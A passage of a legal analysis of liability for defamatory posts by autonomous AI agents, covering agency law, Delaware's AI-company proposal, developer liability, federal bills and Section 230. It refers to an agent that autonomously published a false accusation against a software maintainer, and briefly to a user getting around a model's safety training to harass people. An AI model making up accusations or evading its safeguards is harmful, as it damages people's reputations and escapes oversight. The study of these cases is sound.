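Riedl and Desai analyse liability through authority rather than fault. A human agent has implied authority to do what it reasonably understands the task to require. In their example, a person told to send a document overnight for up to $100 may choose the courier, but might have to repay $50 after spending $150. That rule divides a loss between an agent and the person who hired it. It works poorly for defamation, because an AI agent can't repay anything and the victim never agreed to deal with the agent or its operator. An employer can also be liable for a wrong it never authorised, so showing that the agent exceeded its authority wouldn't necessarily protect the operator.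 Riedl and Desai's proposal that agents disclose whom they act for would probably help victims more.

Yao's view is the most favourable to operators. When a user sets a goal and the agent chooses the method, he compares the user to someone who hires an independent contractor, and such a person is generally not liable for how the contractor does the job. If the agent pursues a goal of its own, he compares it to an employee on a "frolic", a departure from the job so complete that the employer is no longer responsible. The developer would then face strict product liability. Courts would classify the harmful step by using the log to determine whether the step served the user's goal, whether the agent had permission for it, and whether it crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation.

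The log questions are useful, but the contractor comparison is less convincing. The usual test is whether the employer had the right to control the work, even if it never used that right. Operators have that right even if they reply "you respond, dont ask me". A victim can also sue a human contractor, but not an AI agent. And a magazine that prints a freelancer's libel is liable as a publisher whatever the freelancer's employment status. In the Shambaugh case, Yao would judge the operator by how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and any warnings they ignored, rather than apply the comparison mechanically.

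Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, also worry that a harmless general instruction will protect the user, because the agent's decisions hide the link between that instruction and the harm. They suggest examining how the system pursued goals, what it predicted and which safeguards it had, as substitutes for intent, foresight and care. This would be useful evidence about the design, but it wouldn't show that an operator doubted a particular accusation, so it would help private plaintiffs more than public figures.

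### Delaware's plan for companies run by AI

In June 2026 a Delaware state committee proposed a different approach, in which an agent could run a company that is liable in its own name. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, call this an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. An AI agent would manage its daily business, and the company could own property, make contracts and take part in lawsuits. Each AIC would have a single owner, and a state committee would have to admit it to a temporary test programme. They argue that this would give victims a definite target for a claim. Both have an interest in the plan, which The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* describes as "the catch". Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State and would chair the committee, and Nay runs Norm Ai, which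 leads the partnership developing the framework.

*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reported on 19 November 2026 that the plan was still a draft and that nobody had introduced it in the state legislature. A legislator involved in the project told Spotlight Delaware (2026) that the legislature wouldn't consider it until 2027. James Comer, who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October to request documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

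The Delaware General Assembly's 2 June draft of *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) addresses an agent's missing state of mind much as Ayres and Balkin propose. It presumes that an agent and its company know any fact the agent holds or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the agent intended its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences.

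This would be a large change for defamation law. In *Sullivan*, a newspaper's archive did not prove that the newspaper knew the truth, whereas an AIC would presumably be treated as knowing any accurate information about the victim that its model could produce. That could help a private plaintiff a great deal. A public figure probably couldn't rely on it, because the Constitution requires clear and convincing proof of actual malice and a state can't replace that proof with a presumption.

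The owner would have much more protection. The principal drafter told Spotlight Delaware that the bill seeks to protect owners from liability for the AI's actions, as an ordinary limited liability company does. If the AIC was adequately capitalised when the agent acted, the owner would not be liable solely because the company was the owner's instrument or because of agency law. That would rule out the instrument argument and the employee analogy. The negligence argument would survive, since the draft preserves liability for the owner's own conduct. The owner would lose the protection by using the company for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or by allowing business that the owner knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose.

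Quinn describes Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco where an AI agent called Luna manages the business, hires staff and posts updates on the shop's blog. Suppose a similar shop were an AIC and its agent falsely wrote that a former employee had stolen from the till. The employee could sue the company without having to identify an anonymous operator, and could seek the signed record of every action that the draft requires the agent to make. To reach the owner's money as well, the employee would need to show something like a careless decision to let the agent write about staff.

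The Delaware General Assembly draft is mainly about business customers, though. Before dealing with them, an AIC would have to disclose the owner's name, the liability shield and where to complain, but it wouldn't have to notify someone it was about to write about. That person would depend heavily on the company's capital for compensation, and the draft leaves the minimum amount to the Secretary of State. Mukherjee and Chang describe a Roman arrangement with a similar limit. A master was fully liable for a transaction he had ordered a slave to make, but otherwise creditors could claim only up to the value of the fund he had set aside for the slave to manage.

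## When the model developer or software supplier is responsible

If an agent's operator is anonymous or has no money, the victim may prefer to sue a company that helped make the agent. Large model developers are rich and easy to find. But a developer's liability may depend on whether it published the text or only supplied a component to someone who did.

### Companies that speak and companies that supply

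OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, the defendants in the main American suits over AI text, all showed the text directly to readers. Google, for example, ran the model that wrote about James Keene, displayed the result above its search results, chose the disclaimer and received the complaints. A class action against xAI over images is similar. Quinn Emanuel reports that the plaintiff sued in January 2026 because xAI's own chatbot, Grok, had allegedly made sexualised deepfakes from photos she had posted.

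Often, a developer supplies the model and an independent operator decides what the agent is for and where it posts. The developer may sell access to a model that runs on the developer's own servers, or it may publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run.

The suits so far offer little guidance on suppliers whose software other people run. Robby Starbuck wrote to a company that was still showing the accusations to its own users, and the warnings in *Walters* appeared in OpenAI's own interface. A supplier has no readers of its own and may never learn of an accusation. Bloomberg Government notes that courts must decide whether a system's owner, developer or deployer is the legal publisher, but no court has yet had to choose between a developer and an independent operator.

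*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) discusses a similar situation, in which someone finds an elaborate way around a model's safety training, connects the model to social media and uses it to bully vulnerable people. The paper suggests that a court might call that person a superseding cause, meaning someone whose later act relieves the developer of responsibility. The more the person modified the system, the stronger the argument is. It is weaker when the operator installed an agent to fix bugs and never asked for an attack.

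### Whether the developer published the post

The most direct claim against a developer is that it published the libel because its model wrote it. Henderson and colleagues expect courts to find that a company acts voluntarily when it builds a chatbot that answers prompts, even if no employee chooses a particular answer. They also cite copyright cases that point the other way, in which courts held that the user is the one who acts when software responds automatically to their request.

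This claim against the developer is harder to make when the model is part of an agent. The model's reply goes to the operator's software, and if the operator doesn't read it, no human receives the accusation until the software posts it. The developer can argue that the operator published it at that point.

The developer might also cite *Anderson v. New York Telephone* (1974). A man had leased telephone equipment that played callers recorded attacks on a bishop. New York's highest court held that the telephone company hadn't published the recordings, even though it had been told about them. The comparison is imperfect because the equipment only played back the customer's words, whereas a language model generates its own.

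A victim could instead allege that the developer aided the operator's wrong. Under the Florida rules applied in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a ruling by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, the helper must actually know about the wrong and give substantial assistance. Carelessly failing to notice the wrong isn't enough, and neither is selling a routine service. A developer that sells the same access to everyone is therefore fairly safe until someone complains. Its risk of liability rises if it then keeps serving an account that it knows is repeating a false accusation, though a developer that published its model's weights has no account to close.

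### Careless design

Negligent design is a more promising claim for a private plaintiff. Musser, Wang and Karr (2024), who supported neither side in *Walters*, suggested in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic* borrowing a test from product liability law, which asks whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. In Georgia, the alternative must have been technically feasible and marketable when the company designed the product. Competitors' practices at the time are important evidence. A plaintiff might show, for instance, that other developers trained their models not to accuse named people of crimes without a source, and that this developer did not.

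Musser and colleagues thought that a company's general awareness of hallucination should not be enough to prove negligence, and Judge Cason took the same view five months later. Musser and colleagues compared a company's conduct after release to an employer's supervision of staff. The company can filter outputs, block claims about a particular person and cut off abusive users, as OpenAI has apparently done in some cases. If it could have controlled the output and didn't try, a court might find it negligent. This argument works against a developer that runs the model on its own servers. If the developer published the model's weights, the plaintiff would have to argue that it was negligent in how it trained the model or in publishing the weights at all.

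The plaintiff must also prove that the better design would probably have prevented this particular post. Suppose a model makes 10 false accusations in every 10,000 posts, and a feasible alternative would have made 6. If nothing else is known about the post, the chance that the alternative would have prevented it is (10 − 6)/10, or 40%. That falls short of the usual "more likely than not" standard, even though the alternative is safer. A plaintiff would have a stronger case with a safeguard aimed at the exact failure, such as a check that a cited page mentions the person accused.

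The operator's configuration also complicates causation. Developers can expect some customers to give their agents combative personalities, so a careless developer would probably still bear some responsibility if the operator used a configuration file like MJ Rathbun's. The developer would probably bear none if the operator had retrained the model to produce smears.

A public figure would also need to prove actual malice. OpenAI argued in *Walters* that this required a specific employee who had drafted, reviewed or known about the output. Musser and colleagues replied that employees who make design decisions could also be responsible if they consciously disregarded a substantial risk of defaming particular public figures. Evidence of such disregard will be rare for a general-purpose model, because its designers seldom have particular public figures in mind.

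In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that defamation law needs no new statute to cover claims published by AI agents. He cites a 1983 Georgia case in which a telephone company faced libel liability for printing a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". He says liability depends on publication and culpability, not on whether a human wrote the words. A developer should therefore be liable if a defective design caused the publication, or if it learned of the false statement and kept publishing it despite a chance to correct it.

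The telephone company had printed the directory itself, so the case is of limited use against a distant supplier. Tracing the harm to a design choice is a bigger difficulty for Dickinson. He acknowledges this problem with self-driving cars, where it may be impossible to tell whether a crash came from the code, the training data or an interaction between systems. His options there are to leave the loss with the victim or to impose strict liability. *Gertz* restricts strict liability for defamation, so many victims would recover nothing.

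### Failure to warn

Failure to warn is an awkward basis for a claim because the supplier warns the operator, not the person the agent writes about. The *Garcia* court noted that a failure-to-warn claim fails if the user didn't read the warnings or already knew the risk. Most operators know that language models make things up, and the supplier has usually told them so.

A more specific warning might help. A framework supplier could tell operators that its software, as installed, posts without approval and lets the agent rewrite its own personality file. The victim would still have to show that the operator would have acted on the warning, which is doubtful for an operator as hands-off as MJ Rathbun's. Henderson and colleagues worry that liability could lead companies to write more boilerplate warnings instead of making their systems more accurate.

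### What the Garcia court decided

Strict product liability would avoid some of these problems, but a court must first accept that the model or software is a product. *Garcia* is the best-known ruling on that question for a chatbot. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide after becoming attached to characters on Character.AI, a chatbot app. She sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google, where the founders had previously worked on language models.

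Courts generally don't treat ideas, words or images as products. They have refused to do so for video games and Dungeons & Dragons books. Henderson and colleagues cite a case in which the publisher of a mushroom guide escaped liability for describing a deadly species as edible. Some courts have made an exception for aeronautical charts and applied strict liability to them.

On 21 May 2025 the Florida court treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not where they arose from "ideas or expressions within the app". The design defects she alleged included the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, and the characters' human mannerisms. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged defects.

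Google was closer to a distant supplier. A component maker can be liable if the component is defective, or if the maker substantially participated in building it into a product and thereby made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google contributed technology and intellectual property, and supplied specialised computing services that the app couldn't exist without. The court found these allegations sufficient at that stage. It added that Google would not have supplied a component if Character.AI had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public.

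A developer that sells ordinary access to thousands of customers participates much less in any one agent. The plaintiff would probably have to show that the model itself was defective. Publishing weights differs from publishing research because anyone who downloads the weights receives the actual component, but the developer doesn't help each operator build an agent.

The ruling has limited authority. The judge assumed that Garcia's allegations were true, and said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. FIRE, a free speech group, criticises her First Amendment analysis as cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Garcia had agreed to settle with all the defendants, according to a court filing of 7 January 2026 that Duffy reported for CNN. The defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The filings contained no admission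 of liability, according to Fortune (2026). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) explains that the court then dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case. The parties settled before any jury had decided whether the app was defective.

### Product liability for a damaged reputation

In *Bots Behaving Badly* (2023), Nina Brown proposed that product liability could fill the gap left by defamation law's focus on the speaker's state of mind. She suggests using it either as a separate claim or to judge fault within a defamation claim. According to Margot Kaminski's review in Jotwell, Brown thinks a model could be defective if its design made defamatory statements likely, for example because the developer trained it on data full of falsehoods, favoured sensational content over accuracy, or failed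 to test the system or guard against hallucination.

The separate product liability claim has two problems beyond the definition of a product. Product liability traditionally covers injury to people and property, and harm to reputation isn't obviously either. The related economic loss doctrine often prevents plaintiffs from using product liability to recover purely financial losses, such as those from a cancelled contract. Brown thinks plaintiffs can overcome the doctrine. Strict liability can also protect bystanders as well as buyers, as the *Garcia* court noted about Florida law. This helps victims of an agent's posts, who usually never used the agent.

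The First Amendment is a bigger obstacle. Kaminski points to *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), in which the Supreme Court required proof of the speaker's mental state to punish threats, because people might otherwise avoid lawful speech for fear of breaking the law. She doubts that the Court would let plaintiffs avoid proving actual malice by bringing a product liability claim, though she sees some room for it in the Court's reasoning. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* raises a similar objection to *Garcia*, arguing that the alleged harm came entirely from what the chatbot said, whatever the plaintiff called the claim.

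That objection is even stronger for defamation, because a plaintiff can't explain how an article damaged their reputation without discussing its words. In a child-safety case, a plaintiff can at least describe a missing age check without mentioning what the chatbot said to the child. Brown's second version is therefore more useful. It keeps the fault requirement and gives a private plaintiff a practical way to prove negligence, which is roughly how Musser and colleagues used her idea.

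### A safe harbour for careful developers

Henderson and colleagues would go further and remove state-of-mind requirements for defamation by AI. A company would be liable only if it hadn't used standard practices to reduce false speech, and one that followed an agreed list of best practices would have a safe harbour from liability. The list might include human feedback in training, limits on especially sensitive topics, and a complaint system for removing false results that stay online. An agent's posts stay online, but the supplier usually can't delete them.

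Under the current rules, a developer that studies and corrects its model's errors creates evidence of what it knew, while one that doesn't look for errors may escape liability. One proposal aims to remove this incentive not to look. It also rejects strict liability, partly because that might lead companies to build models that say only nice things about people, or nothing at all. Such a model might withhold true information about a sexual predator.

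For private plaintiffs the proposal resembles negligence, as its proponents acknowledge. Its most serious weakness is that, like Ayres and Balkin's proposal, it conflicts with *Sullivan* for public figures, where it would change the law the most. The list of best practices is also a problem. Dickinson warns that large technology companies tend to shape the rules meant to restrain them, and a list written around their resources could leave a small open-source project exposed to liability even if it had been careful.

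### Open-source frameworks and agents with several models

The *Garcia* distinction could leave a framework supplier more exposed to liability than a model developer, even though the supplier's software doesn't write the accusation. A complaint that the software posts without approval, or lets an agent edit its own instructions, concerns how the software works rather than the ideas it expresses. A reasonable alternative is also easy to describe, such as requiring the operator's approval by default before the agent publishes anything about a named person.

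The supplier of a free project such as OpenClaw could argue that its software isn't a product, because the definition quoted in *Garcia* refers to property "distributed commercially", which may not include code that volunteers give away. It could also argue that the operator would have changed the code or switched off the approval step anyway, so the lack of an approval step by default didn't cause the post. That would be a strong defence in MJ Rathbun's case, but a much weaker one if a company sold a hosted agent to beginners and gave them no way to review posts.

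Henderson and colleagues expect plaintiffs to pursue a company with assets, not "open-source software being passed around by individuals". It may also be unclear whom to sue over an open-source project, since dozens of volunteers may have contributed and the one who wrote the posting tool may have had nothing to do with the project's defaults.

When an agent switches between models, as MJ Rathbun did according to its operator, it can be hard to prove which developer is responsible. One company's model could misread a web page and invent a bribe, and another's could turn those notes into an article. The first company would say that it published nothing, and the second that its model accurately summarised what it was given. Without the agent's log, the victim may not even be able to prove which models were involved.

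American law has a partial solution to this kind of uncertainty. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, who couldn't prove whose shot had hit him in the eye. California's Supreme Court made each hunter prove that he wasn't responsible. But that rule depended on both hunters having been careless, so someone defamed by an agent would first have to show that every developer had been negligent. A developer with good safeguards shouldn't have to pay just because the operator also used a worse model.

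### Who pays under the contract

Developers' usage policies commonly prohibit defamation and harassment, and their business terms often contain an indemnity, a promise by the operator to cover the developer's losses if someone sues over the operator's use. If a victim wins $200,000 from the developer, the developer can demand that sum from the operator under a valid indemnity. If the operator is anonymous or bankrupt, the developer bears the loss. If the victim instead wins against the operator, a clause limiting the developer's liability may prevent the operator from recovering much of the money from the developer.

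The developer's terms don't bind the victim, who never agreed to them. A clause that makes the operator solely responsible for the output applies only between the operator and the developer, so a court can still find that the developer was negligent towards the victim. Because the victim isn't a party to the terms, they also normally can't sue the developer for failing to enforce its own policy.

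The policy may still be useful evidence. A ban on defamation shows that the developer foresaw the danger. Enforcing the ban by investigating complaints and closing accounts would support the developer's claim that it took reasonable care. An operator's breach of the ban would also help the developer argue that the operator was the superseding cause. An open-source licence usually disclaims all warranties, but the disclaimer too affects only people who accept the licence.

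### The AI LEAD Act and a rival bill

The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would settle some of these questions by statute. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025. It would make AI systems products under federal law and let people sue developers for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties, or a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. Its definition of harm includes "financial or reputational injury". The EU's Product Liability Directive covers software but not damage to reputation as such.

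The bill defines AI systems and developers so broadly that many framework suppliers would probably count as developers. An operator (a "deployer" in the bill) would be liable as a developer if it caused harm by changing the system's purpose or function in an unauthorised and unexpected way, or by intentionally misusing the system. Writing a personality file probably wouldn't qualify as such a change if the framework invites users to write one. If the developer was in the case and able to pay, the court would have to dismiss an operator who wasn't otherwise liable under the bill. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the operator could be liable in its place and then seek reimbursement. The bill would also void contract terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit a developer's liability.

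When applied to defamation, the strict liability provision has the same constitutional problem as Brown's separate claim. The bill's findings state that it sets product liability rules "without implicating expressive speech", which is hard to reconcile with compensating people for reputational injury caused by text. A court might limit the bill to cases with proof of fault, or decide that it doesn't cover defamation.

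The bill has made little progress. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, a tracking page, lists it as referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Senators Peter Welch and Angus King joined as cosponsors in March 2026, but PRIA's *AI LEAD Act* page showed no recorded votes at the end of August. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would instead shield developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, provided the developers publish certain technical information. It would do little to protect the developer behind an agent like MJ Rathbun, whose operator wasn't using it to serve professional clients. Both bills will lapse unless they become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

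## Section 230 and who counts as the author of an agent's text

A victim who can prove every element of defamation may still lose if the defendant is immune under Section 230. The immunity covers only information that someone else provided, so courts will have to decide who provided a post that an agent wrote and no human read.

### A three-step test

The central provision, 47 U.S.C. § 230(c)(1), bars courts from treating a "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". Subsection (f)(3), reproduced in Justia's *2017 US Code* (2017), defines an information content provider as a "person or entity" that is "responsible, in whole or in part," for creating or developing the information.

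Many federal appeals courts require three conditions for Section 230 immunity, as EPIC's *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning* notes. The defendant must provide or use an interactive computer service, such as a website or an app. The claim must treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the information. And the information must have come from someone else. A defendant that fails one condition isn't automatically liable, because the plaintiff still has to prove defamation.

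Nearly everyone who posts or hosts text online meets the first condition. A defamation claim almost always meets the second, because publication is an element of defamation. Disputes about agents will therefore mostly concern the third.

*Zeran v. America Online* (1997) made the immunity so broad. In 1995 an unknown person posted messages on AOL advertising T-shirts with jokes about the Oklahoma City bombing, and told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the messages. Zeran received death threats and complained to AOL, but similar messages kept appearing. He argued that once AOL knew about the messages, it was liable, like a bookshop that knowingly keeps selling a libel.

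The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeal court, disagreed. It held that a distributor is one kind of publisher, so the statute protects distributors too, even after notice. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the safest response to any complaint would be to delete the post without checking whether it was true. In March 2026, Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described to a Senate committee the opposing view that *Zeran* wrongly abolished a long-standing distinction between publishers and distributors (*Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, 2026). Justice Clarence Thomas has also questioned the Fourth Circuit's reading, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on it.

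The leading case on the third condition is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The website made people looking for a room state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and it used the answers to filter listings. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, held that the site had helped to develop this allegedly discriminatory content and wasn't immune for it. But the site was immune for whatever users chose to write in an open comment box. Under the court's test, a defendant helps to develop content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. An editor who deletes the word "not" from a user's message that someone did not steal an artwork meets this test, but an editor who only corrects the message's spelling doesn't.

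Roommates.com eventually won in 2012, because the court decided that the housing laws didn't apply to choosing a roommate.

### Whether a developer is immune for its model's words

ChatGPT falsely told Frederick Riehl that Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The claim came from ChatGPT, because Riehl had supplied a web address and some questions, and the lawsuit at that address didn't mention Walters. OpenAI would therefore probably have failed the third condition. Carson argues more generally that the company is responsible for much of what the model produces because it chooses the training data, adjusts the model and sets the terms on which it runs.

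The best argument for immunity relies on another definition in the statute, which counts an "access software provider" as an interactive computer service. According to subsection (f)(4), reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act*, such a provider's software may "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" and may also reorganise or translate it. Congress evidently expected protected services to process other people's material as well as store it. In *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019), another federal appeal court held that search engines were immune when they turned scam locksmiths' false addresses into pins on a map. On this argument, a language model likewise digests text by millions of authors and reorganises it to answer a user's request, so the developer supplies only a neutral tool.

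These arguments have good replies. An access software provider satisfies the first condition, but it can still be responsible "in part" for the content. The map pins showed locations the locksmiths had supplied, whereas nobody had supplied the accusation against Walters. Baughman (2026), in *Defamation by chatbot*, also cites Eugene Volokh's answer to the claim that models merely remix their training data. Volokh argues that people also speak by rearranging words and patterns they have encountered, and that this doesn't protect them when the result is libel.

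Baughman adds that immunity would leave victims with nobody to sue, since no human wrote the words. This argument is strong for chatbots but weaker for agents, because an agent also has an operator.

Justice Neil Gorsuch touched on the issue in February 2023, during oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations of terrorist videos. He suggested that when AI generates poetry or polemics, it goes beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting content, and that the statute doesn't protect the result. He was plainly drawing on subsection (f)(4). But his remarks weren't a ruling, and the Court disposed of the case that May without interpreting Section 230.

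According to Baughman, no court had explicitly extended Section 230 immunity to generative AI by February 2026. Volokh and Bambauer conclude that the immunity does not protect AI-generated content. Google did not rely on Section 230 in its unsuccessful motion to dismiss *Starbuck*. It may have wanted to avoid risking an unfavourable precedent, so the omission is not a concession that the immunity is unavailable.

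A developer has a better case if the user supplied the lie. Suppose someone tells a model to write that a named senator took a bribe from a builder in 2019. If the model only rewords this, it resembles a word processor, and the developer could fairly say that the accusation came from the user. If the model adds an invented bank account, the developer can't say the same about that detail.

Victims might also try to avoid the statute by suing over a model's design. Hilbert describes *K.G.M. v. Meta*, in which a California judge distinguished publishing decisions, which Section 230 protects, from decisions about design features such as beauty filters, which it doesn't. This distinction is less useful in defamation cases, where the injury comes from the content of the text. A court could treat the design claim as a publication claim, and the outcome would again depend on who provided the text.

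### The operator and the host

The operator of a posting agent is a "user" of the site where the agent posts, and could argue that the text came from the model's developer. The developer could reply that it came from the operator's instructions. If both arguments worked, both would be immune. The words "in whole or in part" prevent this, because two parties can both be content providers for the same post, and neither can then claim that the information came only from the other.

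An operator that gave innocent instructions, such as asking only for bug fixes, could argue that it contributed nothing material to a false claim about bribery. But *Roommates.com* was about separating a website's contribution from words that users had written. Here no other person wrote the accusation, and software the operator was running produced it. No court has ruled on this yet, but a court would probably hold the operator at least partly responsible for creating the post and consider the innocent instructions when deciding whether the operator was careless.

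The hosting platform has the best claim to immunity. GitHub hosted MJ Rathbun's article about Scott Shambaugh but had no part in writing it, and a defamation claim against GitHub over the article would treat it as the publisher. Under *Zeran*, GitHub would have remained immune even if Shambaugh had sent it a detailed list of false statements and it had ignored him. Notice matters much more under European law. Carson opposes immunity for AI developers but accepts that Section 230 may protect a platform that only hosts posts its users generated with AI tools.

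### An author that is neither a person nor an entity

Section 230 gives a host such as GitHub immunity only if "another information content provider" supplied the article, and that provider must be a "person or entity". An AI agent is neither, because current law treats AI as property, as Mukherjee and Chang explain. If the agent were the article's only author, a literal reading of the statute would leave GitHub without immunity for a text it hadn't written.

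Lawyers normally use the phrase "person or entity" for people and organisations, and the definition requires someone who is "responsible" for the information. Both points count against the argument that "entity" means anything that exists, including software.

It makes more sense to look for the person behind the agent. MJ Rathbun's operator says they chose the agent's goal, told it to blog and gave it its own accounts. That is enough to make the operator responsible "in part" for creating what it posted. In the summer of 2026, the Ninth Circuit dealt with a similar problem under the federal hacking law. Techdirt reports that the court treated a person, not the agentic tool, as the one "accessing" a computer, though it can be hard to work out which person. Section 230 is a different statute, but the reasoning carries over easily.

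GitHub needs only one such person, and it doesn't matter who. Even if the operator had no part in creating the article, the model's developer or someone who had tampered with the agent's instructions could fill the role. Hilbert argues that human choices shape every layer of a machine learning system, from its training objective to its deployment. If so, there will always be a candidate.

"Responsible" in this definition means having a part in making the information, not being at fault. An operator could therefore be the content provider, which protects GitHub, and still defeat a negligence claim by showing that it took reasonable care. The victim would then recover nothing from either the operator or GitHub.

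The operator's anonymity wouldn't deprive GitHub of its immunity. Nobody identified the person who posted the T-shirt messages in *Zeran*, and AOL still won. The information has to come from someone else, but the platform doesn't have to name that person. It may have to show that an outsider controlled the account, because Section 230 is a defence and defendants generally have to prove their defences. Sign-up records and login addresses would normally be enough. The result would be different if the records suggested that the platform's own engineers had left a test agent running, because the text would then be the platform's own.

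### Platforms that supply the agent or rewrite the post

Some platforms run their own agents. The chatbot Grok, for example, answers users in public posts on X, and the same corporate group owns both. Someone defamed by a Grok post there would be suing over the group's own output, so the immunity for other people's content would probably not apply. If one subsidiary ran the chatbot and another ran the site, the second might argue that the first was "another entity". A court would then have to examine how much the two companies shared the work.

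A platform can also become a co-author by offering writing tools. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors sued after scammers used Facebook and Instagram advertisements to lure them into buying nearly worthless shares in a Chinese company. The investors alleged that the scammers used Meta's advertising software, including Advantage+ Creative, which uses generative AI to write text and alter images. One executive's likeness appeared in at least 86 versions of the advertisements.

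On 24 March 2026 Chief Judge Richard Seeborg, of a federal trial court in California, refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces much of the decision. Seeborg cited an experiment in which a Reuters journalist asked the tool for an advertisement about making 10% weekly returns. The tool produced one and added new lines such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" Seeborg accepted that the tool wouldn't have written such lines without the scammers' idea, but held that the language was "still the creation of Meta".

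Seeborg also rejected Meta's argument that it knew nothing about the advertisements because software had reviewed them. He wrote that Meta had chosen to use that software and couldn't rely on the choice to claim ignorance. The claim was for aiding fraud, however, and the actual malice rule in defamation is stricter about whose knowledge counts. In his blog post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), Eric Goldman criticises this part of the decision as superficial, because companies now routinely leave screening to machines and the judge barely considered when a machine "knows" something.

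On 11 June 2026 Seeborg dismissed the investors' case under a federal statute that bars many state-law claims over false statements in securities sales. The investors had avoided Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped to write the false statements, but that argument brought their claims within the securities statute. A defamation plaintiff wouldn't have this problem. Proving that the platform wrote the accusation would defeat the Section 230 immunity and also help to prove publication.

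The March ruling on immunity is therefore one trial judge's view of unproven allegations, and it doesn't bind other courts. But in 2024 another judge of the same court also refused to dismiss a similar suit, by the mining magnate Andrew Forrest. That suit had reached the evidence-gathering stage, according to American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout*.

Applied to agents, *Bouck* suggests that a platform risks losing its immunity if it offers to "improve" posts. Suppose an agent writes that a maintainer rejected its code after talking to a rival company, and the platform's headline tool turns this into "Maintainer bribed to block code". The platform could lose immunity for the headline because its tool added the accusation of bribery, but it would probably stay immune for the rest of the post.

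### Platforms that recommend the post

Most platforms also choose which posts to show people. The plaintiffs in *Suddeth v. Meta*, a companion case to *Bouck*, complained that Meta's algorithms had spread scam advertisements to more users. Seeborg dismissed the case the same day. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* quotes his view that the targeting tools were "content neutral on their own".

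The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, took a different approach in *Anderson v. TikTok*. Nylah Anderson, who was ten, died in 2021 after attempting a "Blackout Challenge" that TikTok's algorithm had recommended to her. In August 2024 the court partly reversed the dismissal of her mother's lawsuit and sent it back to the trial court, without deciding whether TikTok was liable. Judge Patty Shwartz wrote that TikTok "is engaged in its own first-party speech" when it chooses what to recommend, as quoted in Claims Journal's *TikTok Must Face Lawsuit Over 10-Year-Old Girl's Death, Court Rules* (2024). In a footnote, the court suggested that TikTok might have had a stronger defense if Nylah had found the video by searching for it.

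EPIC, a digital rights group, thinks the court reached the right result for questionable reasons. The Fourth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *M.P. v. Meta* in 2025, and Hilbert notes that the appeals courts still disagree.

If a platform's feed recommended an agent's accusation to thousands of strangers, the victim could cite *Anderson*. That might defeat Section 230 immunity in some states, but the victim would still have to show that recommending a post amounts to publishing the accusation in it, and that someone at the platform was at fault. It would be difficult to show that anyone there knew about the post before receiving a complaint. *Anderson* would help the victim much more if the platform kept recommending the post after receiving a credible complaint.

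Even a platform with a strong defence may now have to spend longer in court. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that Section 230 is a defence to liability and not a right to avoid being sued. A platform that fails to get a case dismissed at the start therefore can't appeal immediately. Cope (2026) warns in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that this will make lawsuits over users' posts longer and more expensive. Techdirt also criticises the ruling, arguing that the statute's main benefit was to end bad cases early. The ruling doesn't affect a host that wins dismissal at the start, and a site that merely stores an agent's post usually should.

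### Agents that copy, paraphrase and combine

If an agent finds a human's libel and reposts it word for word, the operator has a credible claim to immunity, because Section 230 protects a "user" as well as a provider. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), California's Supreme Court held that a woman who had reposted another person's defamatory article in online discussion groups was immune, even though one of the plaintiffs had told her it was false.

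Section 230 limits the old rule that anyone who repeats a libel is liable for it. A news site that pasted an agent's accusation into a web page could claim immunity for the pasted words, but not for its own retelling or for a printed edition.

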